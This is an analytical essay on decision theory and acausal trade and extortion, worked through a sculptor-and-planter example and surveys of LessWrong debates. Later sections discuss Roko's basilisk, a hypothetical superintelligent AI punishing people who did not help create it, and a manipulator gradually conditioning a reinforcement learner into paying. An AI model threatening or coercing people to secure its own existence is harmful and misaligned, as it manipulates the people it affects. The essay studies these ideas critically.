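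The philosopher Arif Ahmed devised bets that challenge dominance reasoning without relying on a predictor, and Elga uses two of them in a proof. In the first, an agent thinks that a set of deterministic laws, D, is probably true. She can raise her hand to endorse D or keep it down to deny D, and she only wants to be right. It seems obvious that she should raise her hand.

The second bet concerns H, the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with D, implies that she raises her hand now. Suppose she gets $1,000,000 if H is true, and another $1,000 if she keeps her hand down. She can't influence the state of the world in 1900, so by dominance reasoning she should keep her hand down, just as a causalist takes both boxes.

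Elga shows that no theory can recommend both choices if it values each act by its expected result on the supposition that the agent does it. Both CDT and EDT work this way. The proof comes down to four steps:

1. To recommend raising her hand in the first bet, the theory must make D's truth, supposing she raises it, more probable than D's falsity, supposing she doesn't.
2. If she raises her hand and D is true, H must be true. So, supposing she raises it, H is at least as probable as D.
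3. If she keeps her hand down and H is true, D must be false. So, supposing she keeps it down, H is at most as probable as D's falsity.
4. H is therefore more probable on the supposition that she raises her hand. If the prize for H is large enough compared with the bonus, the theory recommends raising her hand in the second bet as well.

Elga surveys several responses available to causalists. If laws of nature only summarize what happens, our acts may influence what the laws are, and the first verdict would be less obvious. Causalists might instead hold the laws fixed and let the past vary with the present act, which would undo the second verdict. Others deny that these are genuine decisions, or exclude from the calculation any combination of act and circumstances that the laws rule out.

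In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco (2023) questions the proof's assumption that the agent evaluates both bets with the same starting probabilities. Fusco treats the laws as an excellent predictor of the agent's choice. As the agent deliberates and becomes more confident about what she will do, she also learns something about what the laws predicted. She leans towards different acts in the two bets, so her probabilities can differ by the time she chooses. A causal agent might then make both choices without contradiction.

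The proof shows that causal reasoning can't be quite as simple as "hold fixed whatever you can't influence". But the proof depends on the laws making some combinations impossible. On the islands, all four outcomes are possible because the planter is fallible, so a causalist could make an exception for Ahmed's bets and still refuse to plant. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) attack dominance more directly, with a case in which they think the best act is causally dominated by another.

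### Backing out at the last moment

Suppose the planter finishes his work in autumn and the sculptor does all of hers in December. All year she has intended to plant trees. In December it occurs to her that the planter has either made statues by now or he hasn't, and nothing she does can change that, so she might as well carve another statue instead of planting trees.

Parfit's Hitchhiker, a standard thought experiment, has the same structure. In the version in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a near-perfect predictor finds someone dying in the desert with no money on her. He will drive her to the city only if he predicts that she will pay him $1,000 once she gets there, which he can't force her to do. A causal agent would see no reason to pay once she reached the cash machine. The predictor knows this and leaves her in the desert, even if she sincerely means to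 pay him.

An accurate planter likewise predicts what the sculptor will do in December, and he foresees that her reasoning will include "the statues are there or they aren't". He doesn't have to be very good at this. Suppose he always recognises a sculptor who will go through with the trade, and detects a late change of mind with probability s. A sculptor who goes through with it gets 10 statues. One who switches gets 11 if he misses the switch and 1 if he detects it, which averages 11 − 10s. Switching is therefore worse if he detects more than one switch in ten. If he detects half of them, a sculptor who switches can expect only 6 statues.

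The causalist accepts this calculation. If the sculptor could have done something in spring to show the planter that she wouldn't switch, she had a good causal reason to do it. Neal gives his participants plenty of time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, because thinking done earlier might affect the prediction. By December, nothing the sculptor thinks can affect the planter. She carves, and isn't surprised to hear that he grew a tree. She and the trader agree about what the planter would have foreseen, but disagree about whether that gives her a reason not to switch now.

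EDT and the policy-based theories also disagree if the sculptor learns what her partner has done. Suppose she receives proof in December that the ten statues exist. Planting is no longer evidence about whether they exist, so an evidential sculptor carves and gets 11. A planter who foresaw that an evidential sculptor would receive the proof would not have carved for her. An FDT or UDT sculptor plants anyway, because that is the procedure or policy that gets statues. An evidential trader is therefore reliable only while she doesn't know what her partner has done, which could be a weakness in an agent that simulates its partners.

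MacAskill thinks that keeping to a policy in such circumstances violates a basic principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that an agent who is certain of each act's outcome should choose the act with the best outcome. In his example, Bomb, an agent must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box costs $100, while the left-hand box is free but contains a bomb that will burn her to death. A long-dead predictor with an error rate of one in a trillion trillion put the bomb there because she predicted that the agent would take the right-hand box. An FDT agent takes the left-hand box and burns to death, because agents whose procedure outputs "left" almost always find no bomb there and save $100.

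Demski defended UDT against MacAskill by arguing that we should judge a policy by the probabilities that applied before the agent saw the boxes. By that standard, taking the left-hand box saves $100 almost every time and carries a one in a trillion trillion chance of a horrible death, so it is a good policy unless the death is as bad as losing 10²⁶ dollars. MacAskill objected that judging by earlier probabilities can't be right, since someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches and then found that she preferred hummus should eat hummus. Demski answered that her best policy all along was to eat whichever she turned out to prefer.

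The Bomb thought experiment makes it hard to believe that an agent should always keep to the best policy. But the principle of Guaranteed Payoffs applies only when the agent is certain of the outcome, and the sculptor normally doesn't know whether the planter carved. Someone who would take the right-hand box in Bomb could therefore still plant the trees.

### Can an agent refuse alone?

If a sculptor refuses to trade for reasons that would persuade others like her, some of them will probably refuse too, even if she imagines everyone else trading as before.

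Suppose the planter starts out thinking it equally likely that reasoning like hers mostly leads to trade or mostly leads to refusal. In the first case, 95 per cent of those who reason this way help, and in the second only 5 per cent do. If she finds herself refusing, she should be 95 per cent sure that she is in the second case, so the chance that he carves is 9.5 per cent. If she finds herself planting, the chance is 90.5 per cent.

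| | Chance that the planter carves | Statues she can expect |
|---|---|---|
| She plants | 90.5% | 9.05 |
| She refuses | 9.5% | 1.95 |

Refusing doesn't leave her with less than her baseline of one statue, but it is strong evidence that she lives in a world where agents like her and the planter don't trade. An evidential agent counts this against refusing, while a causal agent accepts the evidence and still refuses, because refusing only reveals what sort of world she is in. If the planter were an exact copy of her in exactly the same situation, she couldn't refuse without the planter refusing too.

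Schwarz thinks that agents who follow functional decision theory (FDT) can give too much weight to others who reason as they do. He imagines a man who knows that having children would make his life miserable, and who believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, the man probably wouldn't exist, and he would rather exist in misery than not at all. So, following FDT, he has children and a much worse life than someone following causal decision theory would have. One reader objected that the story is impossible if every ancestor reasoned identically, since the first of them would have had no such reason to have children. Schwarz replied that he had meant the father to be only a probable match.

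Armstrong describes an agent that can refuse alone. He imagines a very large number of humans who share one goal, with one of them chosen to decide for everybody. By coincidence, her way of making decisions has no connection with anyone else's. Distant agents can't know that and have only a statistical picture of humans. If there are a million people, her disposition changes that picture by only one part in a million. If she would gain 10 from the distant agents' help and lose 1 by helping them, she can expect about 0.00001 in return for cooperating. She should refuse, and humanity still gets whatever help the others' dispositions would attract. If she also wants something different from everyone else, she has even less to gain by cooperating.

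The community can't exploit this by choosing odd people on purpose, because an odd decision-maker would then be a predictable result of how humans organise themselves, and distant agents would allow for it. An individual who wants to use Armstrong's case as an excuse has a similar problem. Many agents could find the argument "I am unusual, so I can safely refuse" convincing, and an agent that refuses because of it is reasoning just as they do. To refuse alone, she needs evidence that her decision is disconnected from theirs.

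An unusual agent also has more trouble finding partners. No distant agent knows that it exists, and it cannot tell them. It may take its own existence as evidence that agents of its type are fairly common, but as Armstrong points out, only agents of that type have this evidence, and they are the ones it could trade with most.

### If the agent might be a simulation

So far the causal agent has refused every time, but she may have a causal reason to trade if the planter predicts her by simulating her.

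Neal argues that near-perfect prediction would require simulating the agent's thoughts, which is beyond present technology and perhaps beyond any. If functionalists are right that consciousness depends on what a system does and not on what it is made of, the simulation would be conscious and its experience would be just like the real person's. An agent facing Newcomb's boxes therefore couldn't tell whether she was the real person or the simulation. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million, so Neal thinks CDT recommends taking one box. If the simulations are somewhat unreliable and the predictor runs several, she may do best to choose at random.

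On the islands, a simulated sculptor who plants causes the planter to carve ten real statues, while a real sculptor who plants loses one. Neither sculptor values simulated statues. A sculptor who follows causal decision theory should therefore plant if she thinks there is more than a 1 in 11 chance that she is simulated.

This works for the sculptor because she wants statues to exist, no matter who sees them. A commenter on MacAskill's critique pointed out that it doesn't work for an agent who cares only about her own future. If she is the simulation, it ends as soon as she chooses, so she has nothing to gain. She therefore acts as if she were real and refuses on causal grounds.

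The planter also needs a reason to carve. Once he has watched the simulated sculptor plant, a causal planter gets one more tree by growing it himself instead of carving. He will carve only if he suspects that he may be the sculptor's simulation. A trade between two causal agents would therefore require each to simulate the other and to be unsure whether it is itself a simulation. If either predicts the other by statistics or by proof instead, the causal reason to trade disappears.

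In the discussion of the forum post *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade*, its writer counts simulation-based trade under CDT as acausal trade, and thinks that EDT and UDT also favour trading, at least on a first pass. Trade would require only some powerful agents to follow one of these theories. A sceptic replied that every formal decision theory so far has serious flaws, so nobody can yet use one to derive acausal trade with confidence. The sceptic added that the field went half a century before anyone thought updatelessness worth investigating, which suggests that people are poor at surveying all the plausible theories. These objections give equally good reason to doubt that trade must occur and that a rational agent must refuse it.

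### Agents with nothing to gain

A sculptor who cares only about statues on her own island gains nothing from the planter's ten statues, so CDT, EDT and the policy-based theories all recommend that she carve.

Most agents would probably fall between her and the original sculptor. With a dependence of 0.8, planting is worthwhile under EDT if the sculptor values a distant statue more than an eighth as much as one at home. If she values it less than that, she can accept every argument for acausal trade and still be right to refuse this trade.

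## When refusal is met with a threat

Suppose the planter's island has a field of statues made by a people who died out long ago. The sculptor values them as much as new ones. The planter doesn't care about them, but he could smash five by giving up the year he would otherwise spend growing his one tree. His policy is to leave the statues alone if he predicts that the sculptor will plant trees, and to smash five if he predicts that she won't.

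If his predictions are correct, the number of statues in the world changes over the year as follows:

| | She plants trees | She carves a statue |
|---|---|---|
| There is no planter | 0 | +1 |
| He makes the usual offer | +10 | +1 |
| He makes the threat | 0 | −4 |

With no partner, she gains one statue, which is her baseline. When the planter makes an offer, she can always get that much by refusing. When he makes the threat, she ends up one statue below the baseline if she gives in and five below it if she refuses. The argument that refusing is safe depends on the partner taking nothing from an agent that refuses, but this planter does take something.

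He can threaten her without any contact, just as he can trade with her, because she cares about statues she will never see. If she cared only about her own island, he would have no way to threaten her.

### Telling a threat from an offer

If the planter had never thought about the sculptor, he would have grown his tree and left the statues standing. He gives up the tree only to influence her. This suggests that a partner is making a threat if it would act against its own interests and harm the other agent purely to influence that agent's choice. The planter isn't making a threat when he merely declines to carve ten statues for her, because declining suits him anyway.

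*Factors of extortion scenarios* gives an example in which Alice and Bob each own $10,000. Alice can press a button that wipes out everything Bob has and costs her $500, and she says she will press it unless he pays her $1,000. The essay defines extortion by comparison with a "default", which might be what an agent would do if it were just maximising its own utility. Alice would never press the button by default, so her threat is extortion.

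Vladimir Nesov, a contributor to LessWrong, doubts that the default is well defined. In *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”*, he points out that by the time an agent has to decide whether to give in, the blackmailer has already acted, so both know the default didn't happen. Many other things didn't happen either, and the payoffs alone don't show which of them to use for comparison. If the default is that someone blows up your car, then leaving it intact benefits you, and charging you for that would be ordinary trade.

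Nesov suspects that "blackmail" is just what people call a situation once they sense they shouldn't cooperate. If so, the advice never to give in to blackmail doesn't help much, because the hard part is deciding what counts as blackmail.

One commenter defended the default by pointing out that blowing up a car takes effort and leaving it alone doesn't. Nesov replied that effort also has to be measured from some starting point, which could just as well be a world in which the Flying Spaghetti Monster hands over $1,000. The commenter answered that a blackmailer can actually leave people alone. Someone who had convincingly committed to refuse might never have received the demand, whereas no commitment could have produced the monster. This seems right, but it doesn't fully answer Nesov, who wanted to know why a reasoner may treat one unreal situation as relevant and not the other. FDT has the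 same gap, because it has no agreed method for reasoning from false suppositions.

Another commenter suggested asking what the other agent would have done if it had thought its counterpart couldn't respond to incentives. This test is close to the no-partner baseline, and it gives clear answers in some awkward cases. Suppose a passer-by demands $1,000 to pull a drowning child out of a pond. He is making a threat if he would otherwise have saved the child for nothing, and an offer if he would have walked on.

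So a demand that would be a threat from a kind man can be an offer if the man is callous. As the commenter pointed out, this gives agents a reason to become callous. A planter who trained himself to enjoy smashing statues would smash them by default, and could then "offer" to stop. The sculptor could apply the test to his decision to acquire the taste. If he did it to get trees from her, it was itself a sacrifice meant to influence her. But she would need to know his history, which is hard to learn from another island.

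The two comparisons can also classify the same act differently. A third commenter mentioned nineteenth-century railway companies that fitted uncomfortable benches in third class so that more people would buy second-class tickets. The bench is an offer if we compare it with what would have happened had the company not existed, because the third-class passenger would have had no seat. But it is a threat compared with what the company would have provided if it hadn't considered how passengers would respond, since the seat would have been better.

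In the discussion of his essay *Implicit extortion*, Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind FairBot, suggests that we could use reputation to define the difference between extortion and trade. He notes that people are worse off if others expect them to pay extorters, but better off if others expect them to pay trading partners. By this definition, the planter's policy towards the old statues is a threat, because he would have left them alone if he had expected the sculptor to refuse.

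A reader objected with harder cases, such as a landlord who will lock a tenant's storage unit unless she pays $60, and a café that makes coffee a little less carefully for customers who don't tip. Christiano replied that people make threats because they expect them to change someone's behaviour. That doesn't settle these cases, because people make ordinary offers for the same reason. His definition by reputation also depends on how others would treat a known refuser. This is a counterfactual, but an agent can sometimes estimate it from how others treat refusers now.

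A threat in this sense isn't always bad. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that a law punishing people who fail to help in an emergency is technically extortion, since a pure egoist would otherwise walk past. Most people still benefit from such a law.

### Paying or refusing

An agent that may face threats can adopt a policy of paying or a policy of refusing. Let c be what it loses by paying, and h the harm it suffers if the other agent carries out the threat, which happens with probability r after a refusal. An agent that pays receives a threat with probability t1, and an agent that refuses receives one with probability t0. The payer can expect to lose t1 × c and the refuser t0 × r × h, so refusing is better when

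t0 × r × h < t1 × c.

Suppose c is 2, h is 20, r is 0.5 and t1 is 0.5.

| Chance that a refuser is threatened (t0) | Paying loses | Refusing loses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 2 |

With these numbers, refusing is the better policy only if it reduces the chance of a threat by more than four fifths. The losses are relative to the no-partner baseline, so even the better policy leaves the agent below that baseline. A refuser stays at the baseline only if nobody threatens it or nobody carries out a threat.

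In this deterrence argument, the benefit of refusing comes entirely from the threats it discourages other agents from making. Once a threat has arrived, the agent in the example loses 2 by giving in and can expect to lose 10 by refusing.

The inequality assumes that paying always prevents the harm. If the other agent still carried out a tenth of its threats after being paid, the payer would lose another 2 on average each time it paid. Its total expected loss would rise from 1 to 2, so refusing would be no worse than paying even if t0 were 0.2. Payment can also attract further demands. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that meeting a $10,000 demand may cost the victim much more than $10,000 if others learn of the payment. By contrast, an agent known to accept good trades benefits, because it tends to receive more good offers.

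Alice gains $1,000 if Bob pays, and loses $500 if he refuses and she presses the button. Threatening him is worthwhile for her if she thinks there is more than a one in three chance that he will pay, so to deter her, Bob has to convince her that the chance is lower than that.

Bob could also prepare a counterthreat. In the essay's extended example, he has his own button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If he is certain to press it whenever she presses hers, carrying out her threat costs her $2,500 in total. Her threat is then worth making only if she is at least 71 per cent sure that he will pay. But if she does press her button, the harm to Bob rises from $10,000 to $11,000.

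A refuser gains nothing from deterrence if the threatener can't tell that it would refuse. Suppose this sculptor's decision is unconnected to other sculptors' decisions, and the planter knows only that most sculptors give in. He is as likely to threaten her as he is any other sculptor, so t0 equals t1. In the numerical example, her expected loss is 5 if she refuses and 1 if she gives in. But if many sculptors refuse and the planter knows it, he has little reason to threaten any of them.

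Refusing is therefore partly a public good. The refuser bears the risk of harm, while every potential victim benefits if threats become less profitable. *Factors of extortion scenarios* compares measures against extortion to a Prisoner's Dilemma with many players, since each would prefer that the others take them. As in trade, an agent that follows EDT or a policy-based theory has an extra reason to refuse if its refusal is correlated with those of similar agents.

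The same connection may discourage agents from making threats. If Alice reasons like many other people, her decision to threaten Bob is evidence that somebody will threaten her. According to the essay, an updateless agent might go further and refuse to extort anyone, even after learning that it holds the button, because it could as easily have been the victim. If Bob pays, $1,000 moves from him to Alice with no combined loss, but if Alice carries out her threat, they lose $10,500 in total. An agent equally likely to be Alice or Bob could therefore expect to lose if agents generally made threats.

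### What each decision theory recommends

Once a threat arrives, a causal agent treats the threatener's decision as settled and chooses the smaller loss. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with Mechanical Blackmail, in which a blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and the agent. She has written a program that will publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless the agent sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program once it is running, so she starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay.

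CDT and EDT both recommend paying once the letter has come, because losing $1,000 is much better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer foresees this and starts the program. An FDT agent considers what follows from each output of her decision procedure. If it outputs "pay", the letter comes and she loses $1,000. If it outputs "refuse", the blackmailer predicts that and sends no letter, so the agent refuses.

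FDT doesn't always recommend refusing. Suppose the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09 per cent of refusers. A refuser then loses $900 on average, while a payer always loses $1,000, so the FDT agent still refuses. If the error rate were more than 0.1 per cent, she would pay. This comparison is the inequality above with t1 and r both equal to 1.

About one refuser in 1,100 receives the letter anyway. She knows for certain that she will lose $1,000,000 by refusing and $1,000 by paying, yet under FDT she should still refuse. This verdict conflicts with MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, as in the Bomb case. A causalist who receives the letter can pay while agreeing that refusers do better on average.

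A causal agent would gladly bind itself to refuse before the blackmailer made her prediction. This might seem to remove the practical difference between the theories, but Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe a case in which it doesn't. In their Retro Blackmail problem, a wealthy computer program trades on the stock market, and events unfold in this order:

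1. An honest researcher who is very good at predicting programs obtains the trader's original source code.
2. The trader learns of this and has a chance to rewrite itself so that it would refuse any demand.
3. The researcher uses the original code to predict whether the trader will end up paying, taking into account any rewriting it would do.
4. If confident of payment, the researcher releases a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the trader pays $100 million.

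The researcher gains $100 million if the trader pays and loses $150 million if it refuses. Releasing the virus would therefore make money on average only if the chance of payment were above 60 per cent, and this researcher is cautious and wants a higher chance than that.

A causal trader pays once the virus is out, since losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. It also turns down the chance to rewrite itself to refuse, because the researcher's prediction is based on the old code and the rewrite can't change it. If the researcher has predicted that the trader will refuse, no virus is coming and the rewrite is unnecessary. If the researcher has predicted that it will pay, the virus is coming, and a trader that has bound itself to refuse will lose $150 million instead of $100 million.

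By this reasoning, the rewrite can never help and might cost $50 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that a causal trader might even pay $49 million to avoid the rewrite. But the researcher can follow the same reasoning from the trader's original code, so the researcher releases the virus and the trader pays.

Choosing a whole policy in advance doesn't solve the problem if the agent still evaluates policies by what they cause. Soares and Fallenstein find that an updateless version of CDT refuses to pay in a simpler case where the researcher studies the agent's current code, but pays in Retro Blackmail. To refuse there, the agent also has to recognise that its old and new code carry out the same reasoning.

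A version of UDT that searches for proofs can refuse the threat. It ranks the possible outcomes, from best to worst, as $0, −$100 million and −$150 million, and looks for a policy that it can prove leads to the best one. It can prove that refusing leads to $0, because the researcher's model of the trader refuses too and the virus never appears. It has no such proof for paying, since a trader that pays receives the virus, so it refuses. This version of UDT works only when suitable proofs exist.

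Soares and Fallenstein mention only that EDT has a similar instability, without working through its verdict in detail. An evidential trader certainly pays once it knows the virus is out. But if it considers rewriting itself before it knows whether the virus is coming, doing so looks like favorable evidence about what the researcher will predict from the old code. It would then seem to have a reason to rewrite itself that the causal trader lacks.

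| | Before the virus | If the virus comes | Result if the researcher predicts correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Doesn't rewrite itself | Pays | Loses $100 million |
| EDT | May rewrite itself | Pays unless it has done so | Loses nothing if it rewrites itself, otherwise $100 million |
| FDT and UDT | Have no need to | Refuse | Lose nothing |

One way to patch CDT would be to have the trader act as it would have committed to act before anyone copied its code. This helps if a commitment at some earlier moment could have affected both the trader and the copy. Two agents that arose independently, in regions that have never been in contact, have no such moment in their past, so the patch gives a causal agent no reason to take account of any match in their reasoning.

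EDT has its own weakness. In another of Soares and Fallenstein's cases, a trader thinks there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher finds out whether the scandal is real and predicts how the trader would respond to a message asking for $100 million. The researcher sends the message in only two cases: there is no scandal and the trader will pay, or there is a scandal and the trader won't. The message explains all this.

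A trader who follows evidential decision theory pays, because paying would be evidence that there is no scandal. Causal decision theory and the policy-based theories recommend refusing, because the trader's answer doesn't affect whether there is a scandal.

| | When the message comes | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Trader that pays | 99.6% of the time, when there is no scandal | $100.2 million |
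| Trader that refuses | 0.4% of the time, when there is a scandal | $0.6 million |

A trader that refuses loses, on average, exactly what it would have lost to the scandal without the researcher, so refusing keeps it at its baseline. The researcher also can't cause or prevent the scandal, so by our definition he hasn't made a threat. EDT counts any correlation as a reason to act, so a stranger can exploit a trader that follows it by arranging a correlation between the trader's payment and good news.

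### Extortion without a demand

An agent that refuses threats on principle still has to recognise them. In *Implicit extortion*, Christiano describes a manipulator who never states any terms but does something harmful whenever the target fails to act as he wants. The target learns from experience to avoid the harm.

Christiano's targets are mostly reinforcement learners, which are programs that try different actions and repeat the ones that bring rewards. Suppose the manipulator asks for $100 each day. If the program doesn't pay, he launches an attack that costs him $500 and the program $150. The program soon learns that paying is cheaper, but it still refuses one time in ten because it occasionally tries other actions. Over ten days, the manipulator collects $900 and spends $500 on one attack, for a profit of $400. He would break even if the program refused one time in six.

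Teaching the program to pay may be expensive, since it will often refuse at first. Christiano points out that the manipulator can begin with rewards instead. He might send back $20 whenever the program sends him $10, then gradually reduce his payments, and start punishing refusals only once paying has become a habit. The offer gradually becomes a threat. At each stage, the program compares paying with not paying and finds paying better. It keeps no record of what it would have had without the manipulator, so it doesn't detect when it falls below that level.

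A human would easily recognize a daily demand for $100 as extortion, but other threats are harder to detect. Suppose a company's rival runs a smear campaign every time the company changes its product. The company sees only that customers become unhappy after each change. If customers really dislike the changes, the company should make fewer of them. If the rival is behind the complaints, the company may do better to keep making changes until the rival gives up. The company's evidence could be the same in both cases.

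A better decision theory doesn't solve this problem. Christiano says UDT usually avoids extortion because the agent sees a logical link between being willing to give in and becoming a target. An agent that doesn't know why the harm follows can't see the link, so it gives in too. He concludes there is no "silver bullet", and that agents have to consider who might be manipulating them and what the manipulators stand to gain. He thinks vindictiveness protects people to some extent, but probably not against, say, a social network that subtly punishes users for staying away.

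The sculptor can't learn in this way, because she never sees what happens to the old statues. She could still make a similar mistake. Suppose she concludes from general reasoning that old statues tend to get smashed in worlds where sculptors carve, but doesn't work out why. If she follows EDT, she then has a reason to plant trees. If she realised that planters smash statues only because sculptors give in, she would also see a reason to be the kind of sculptor who doesn't give in.

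### Roko's basilisk

The best-known alleged case of acausal extortion is Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment named after the LessWrong user who proposed it in 2010. In it, a future superintelligent AI punishes people who knew it might one day exist but didn't help create it. People who foresee the punishment would supposedly help now, so the AI could influence events before it existed. This would be a threat because the punishment would use up resources and serve only to influence people.

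*Worrying less about acausal extortion*, a post by a LessWrong moderator, reproduces a 2014 statement in which Yudkowsky explained why he didn't think the basilisk works. His first reason is that the AI would have no incentive to carry out the threat. By the time it could punish anyone, people would already have helped or not, and punishing them would use up resources without changing that. An AI that follows CDT would therefore not punish anyone.

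Yudkowsky acknowledged that he was less certain about other decision theories, because any theory that lets two agents cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma might also give the AI a reason to carry out its threat. But he argued that such agents need to know a lot about each other, even when both are trying to cooperate, and that nobody on Earth knew enough to become a target, even on purpose.

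The AI would also do best by having people believe its threat and then not carrying it out. It has a reason to follow through only if people are more likely to help when it really would punish refusers than when it is bluffing. A person who can't tell the difference is equally likely to help in both cases, just as a trader who can't tell an honest partner from a dishonest one is equally likely to cooperate with either. Yudkowsky added that even if people could learn enough to tell the difference, they would have no good reason to, because doing so would only give a blackmailer an incentive to carry out its threats.

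That last point is the deterrence argument again. Threatening people is worthwhile for the AI only if it can expect some of them to give in, so anyone who decides to give in helps create the reason for making the threats.

One commenter on the post doubted that the AI would need people to have such detailed knowledge. If punishing people made them even slightly more likely to help, the commenter argued, it might be worthwhile for an AI whose existence was at stake. This would be a good objection if there were even a slight connection between what the AI will really do and what people expect of it, but the commenter doesn't explain where that connection would come from. People's expectations today come from arguments about what such an AI might do, and those expectations would be the same if the AI were going to bluff.

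Another reply is that the deterrence argument shows only why threats fail against people who refuse, so it doesn't reassure someone who fears they would give in. Yudkowsky's argument about knowledge does apply to that person, since the AI can save itself the effort of punishing anyone who can't detect a bluff. He also said there were further obstacles but chose not to discuss them in case someone found a way around them, so readers can't assess them.

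Another commenter agreed that extortion between humans and AIs probably doesn't work, but worried that two advanced AIs might be able to model each other well enough to tell a real threat from a bluff. Yudkowsky's argument, which depends on ignorance, would then no longer apply, and the AIs would have to rely on deterrence. Deterrence works only if a potential threatener can foresee that its target will refuse and hasn't already committed to carrying out the threat.

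## Whether commitment or deliberate ignorance protects an agent

A threatener who foresees a refusal has no reason to make his threat, unless he has already committed himself to it. An agent might therefore try to act before he commits, either by committing to refuse or by making sure it never learns of any threat.

### The Countess and the Baron

Armstrong's *The Blackmail Equation* sets out a model of blackmail that he learned from Yudkowsky. A Countess and a Baron have had an affair, and the Baron wants money to keep quiet. If the affair becomes public, each of them loses 100. If she pays, she gives him 10.

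| | She pays | She doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| He reveals the affair | Baron −90, Countess −110 | Baron −100, Countess −100 |
| He keeps quiet | Baron 10, Countess −10 | Baron 0, Countess 0 |

The Countess can only pay or not pay. The Baron acts after her, so he can choose a rule for responding to what she does. He has four possible rules, and for each one he works out what she would do if she knew he was following it.

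| The Baron's rule | Her best reply | Baron gets | Countess gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal only if she doesn't pay | Pay | 10 | −10 |
| Reveal only if she pays | Don't pay | 0 | 0 |
| Always reveal | Don't pay | −100 | −100 |
| Never reveal | Don't pay | 0 | 0 |

The first rule is blackmail, and it is the only one that earns him anything. Because she pays, he never has to reveal the affair, so it doesn't matter to him that revealing it would ruin him too. He could even threaten to burn down his own palace as well. This works only if he is certain that she will pay. If she might not, a threat that would harm him more to carry out is a worse gamble.

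The Baron wins because the Countess treats his rule as a fact she can't influence, and he knows she does. Yudkowsky calls his position a "superior epistemic vantage". The predictor in Newcomb's problem has the same advantage over the person choosing boxes. Armstrong argues that two agents can't have this advantage over each other, because each would have to take the other's rule as given while the other was still adjusting it.

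Suppose we reverse the positions, so that the Countess chooses a rule and the Baron takes it as given. If her rule is never to pay, blackmail gets him −100 and silence gets him 0, so he keeps quiet. She gets 0, as she would if he had never thought of blackmailing her. Blackmail benefits him only if it changes what she does, and under this rule no threat can change it.

Someone else could also protect the Countess. In Armstrong's example, her brother the Archduke promises to shoot the Baron if he adopts either of the two rules that would expose her for not paying. If the Baron has to take that promise as given, she is safe without committing to anything herself.

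Readers of the post argued about which of the two would take the other's rule as given. One asked what would stop the Countess from having committed long ago never to pay. Another answered that whoever commits first wins, since a Countess who hears that the Baron is already bound will pay anyway. A third replied that there is no "first", because an agent's source code determines what it will do in every situation, including those it hasn't met yet.

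The two sides came closer to agreement once they stopped discussing the dates of commitments. A commitment helps an agent if the other agent learns of it, or infers it, before choosing its own commitment. Committing "first" can mean little else on islands that share no clock and exchange no messages.

### Four pairs of programs

A commitment never to give in has the same form as a commitment to threaten regardless. In both cases, the agent decides what it will do and ignores what the other agent decides.

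For example, the planter can smash five old statues, but then he can't grow his own tree. If he threatens the sculptor and she gives in, he grows his tree and also gets her ten trees.

Suppose each of them writes a program to make the decision, and each program can run the other. A committed program gives the same answer whatever the other program does. The planter's conditional program threatens her if it finds that her program gives in, and otherwise leaves her alone. Her conditional program gives in if it finds that his program threatens her, and otherwise refuses.

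| Sculptor's program | Planter's program | What happens | Statues | Trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committed to refusing | Conditional | He leaves her alone | +1 | +1 |
| Conditional | Committed to threatening | He threatens and she gives in | 0 | +11 |
| Committed to refusing | Committed to threatening | He smashes five statues | −4 | 0 |
| Conditional | Conditional | Neither program halts | – | – |

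When only one program is committed, the other adapts to it, and the agent with the committed program gets what they want. When both are committed, neither adapts, and both agents do worse than if he had left her alone. When both are conditional, each program waits for the other, so neither ever returns an answer.

If we replaced "threaten", "give in" and "refuse" with ones and zeros, nothing in the code would show which program belonged to the victim and which to the threatener. So the logic of commitment alone can't prove that committing protects victims, because the same proof with the labels swapped would show that committing protects threateners.

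Forcing the last pair to halt doesn't settle the contest either. Oesterheld's repair, in which each program occasionally answers without simulating the other, led to cooperation because the answer at the end of the chain of simulations suited both sides. Here the two designers would want different answers at that point. Suppose his program occasionally threatens without simulating hers, and hers occasionally refuses without simulating his, both with the same small probability. Each then follows the other's unprompted answer about half the time. If they draw their random numbers separately, the planter smashes statues about a quarter of the time.

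Programs that search for proofs, as FairBot does, have the same difficulty. Suppose the threatener's program threatens if it can prove that the sculptor's gives in, and hers gives in if it can prove that his threatens. By Löb's theorem, both proofs exist, so the sculptor loses because of how her program is phrased. If hers instead refused when it could prove that his leaves her alone, and his left her alone when it could prove that hers refuses, the same theorem would protect her.

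### Commitment races

If the agent that adapts tends to lose, each agent has a reason to commit before it learns anything it might have to adapt to. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on AI risk, called the result a commitment race. His *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. He calls them bullies because they will threaten anyone who won't retaliate and might give in, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless their reputation matters enough to stop them.

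His simplest case is Chicken, a game in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other has to swerve. If both throw out their wheels before looking up, they crash.

The islands can produce the same kind of crash. Suppose that if neither agent commits, the planter leaving the sculptor alone and the sculptor giving in to a threat are equally likely. That is worth an average of 0.5 statues to her and 6 trees to him. Let q be the probability she assigns to his having already committed to threatening. She can expect 1 − 5q statues if she commits to refusing and 0.5 × (1 − q) if she doesn't, so she should commit if q is below one ninth. By the same reasoning, he should commit unless he thinks the probability that she has already committed to refusing is above five sixths.

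If each puts the chance at 10 per cent, both commit. He then spends his year smashing her statues.

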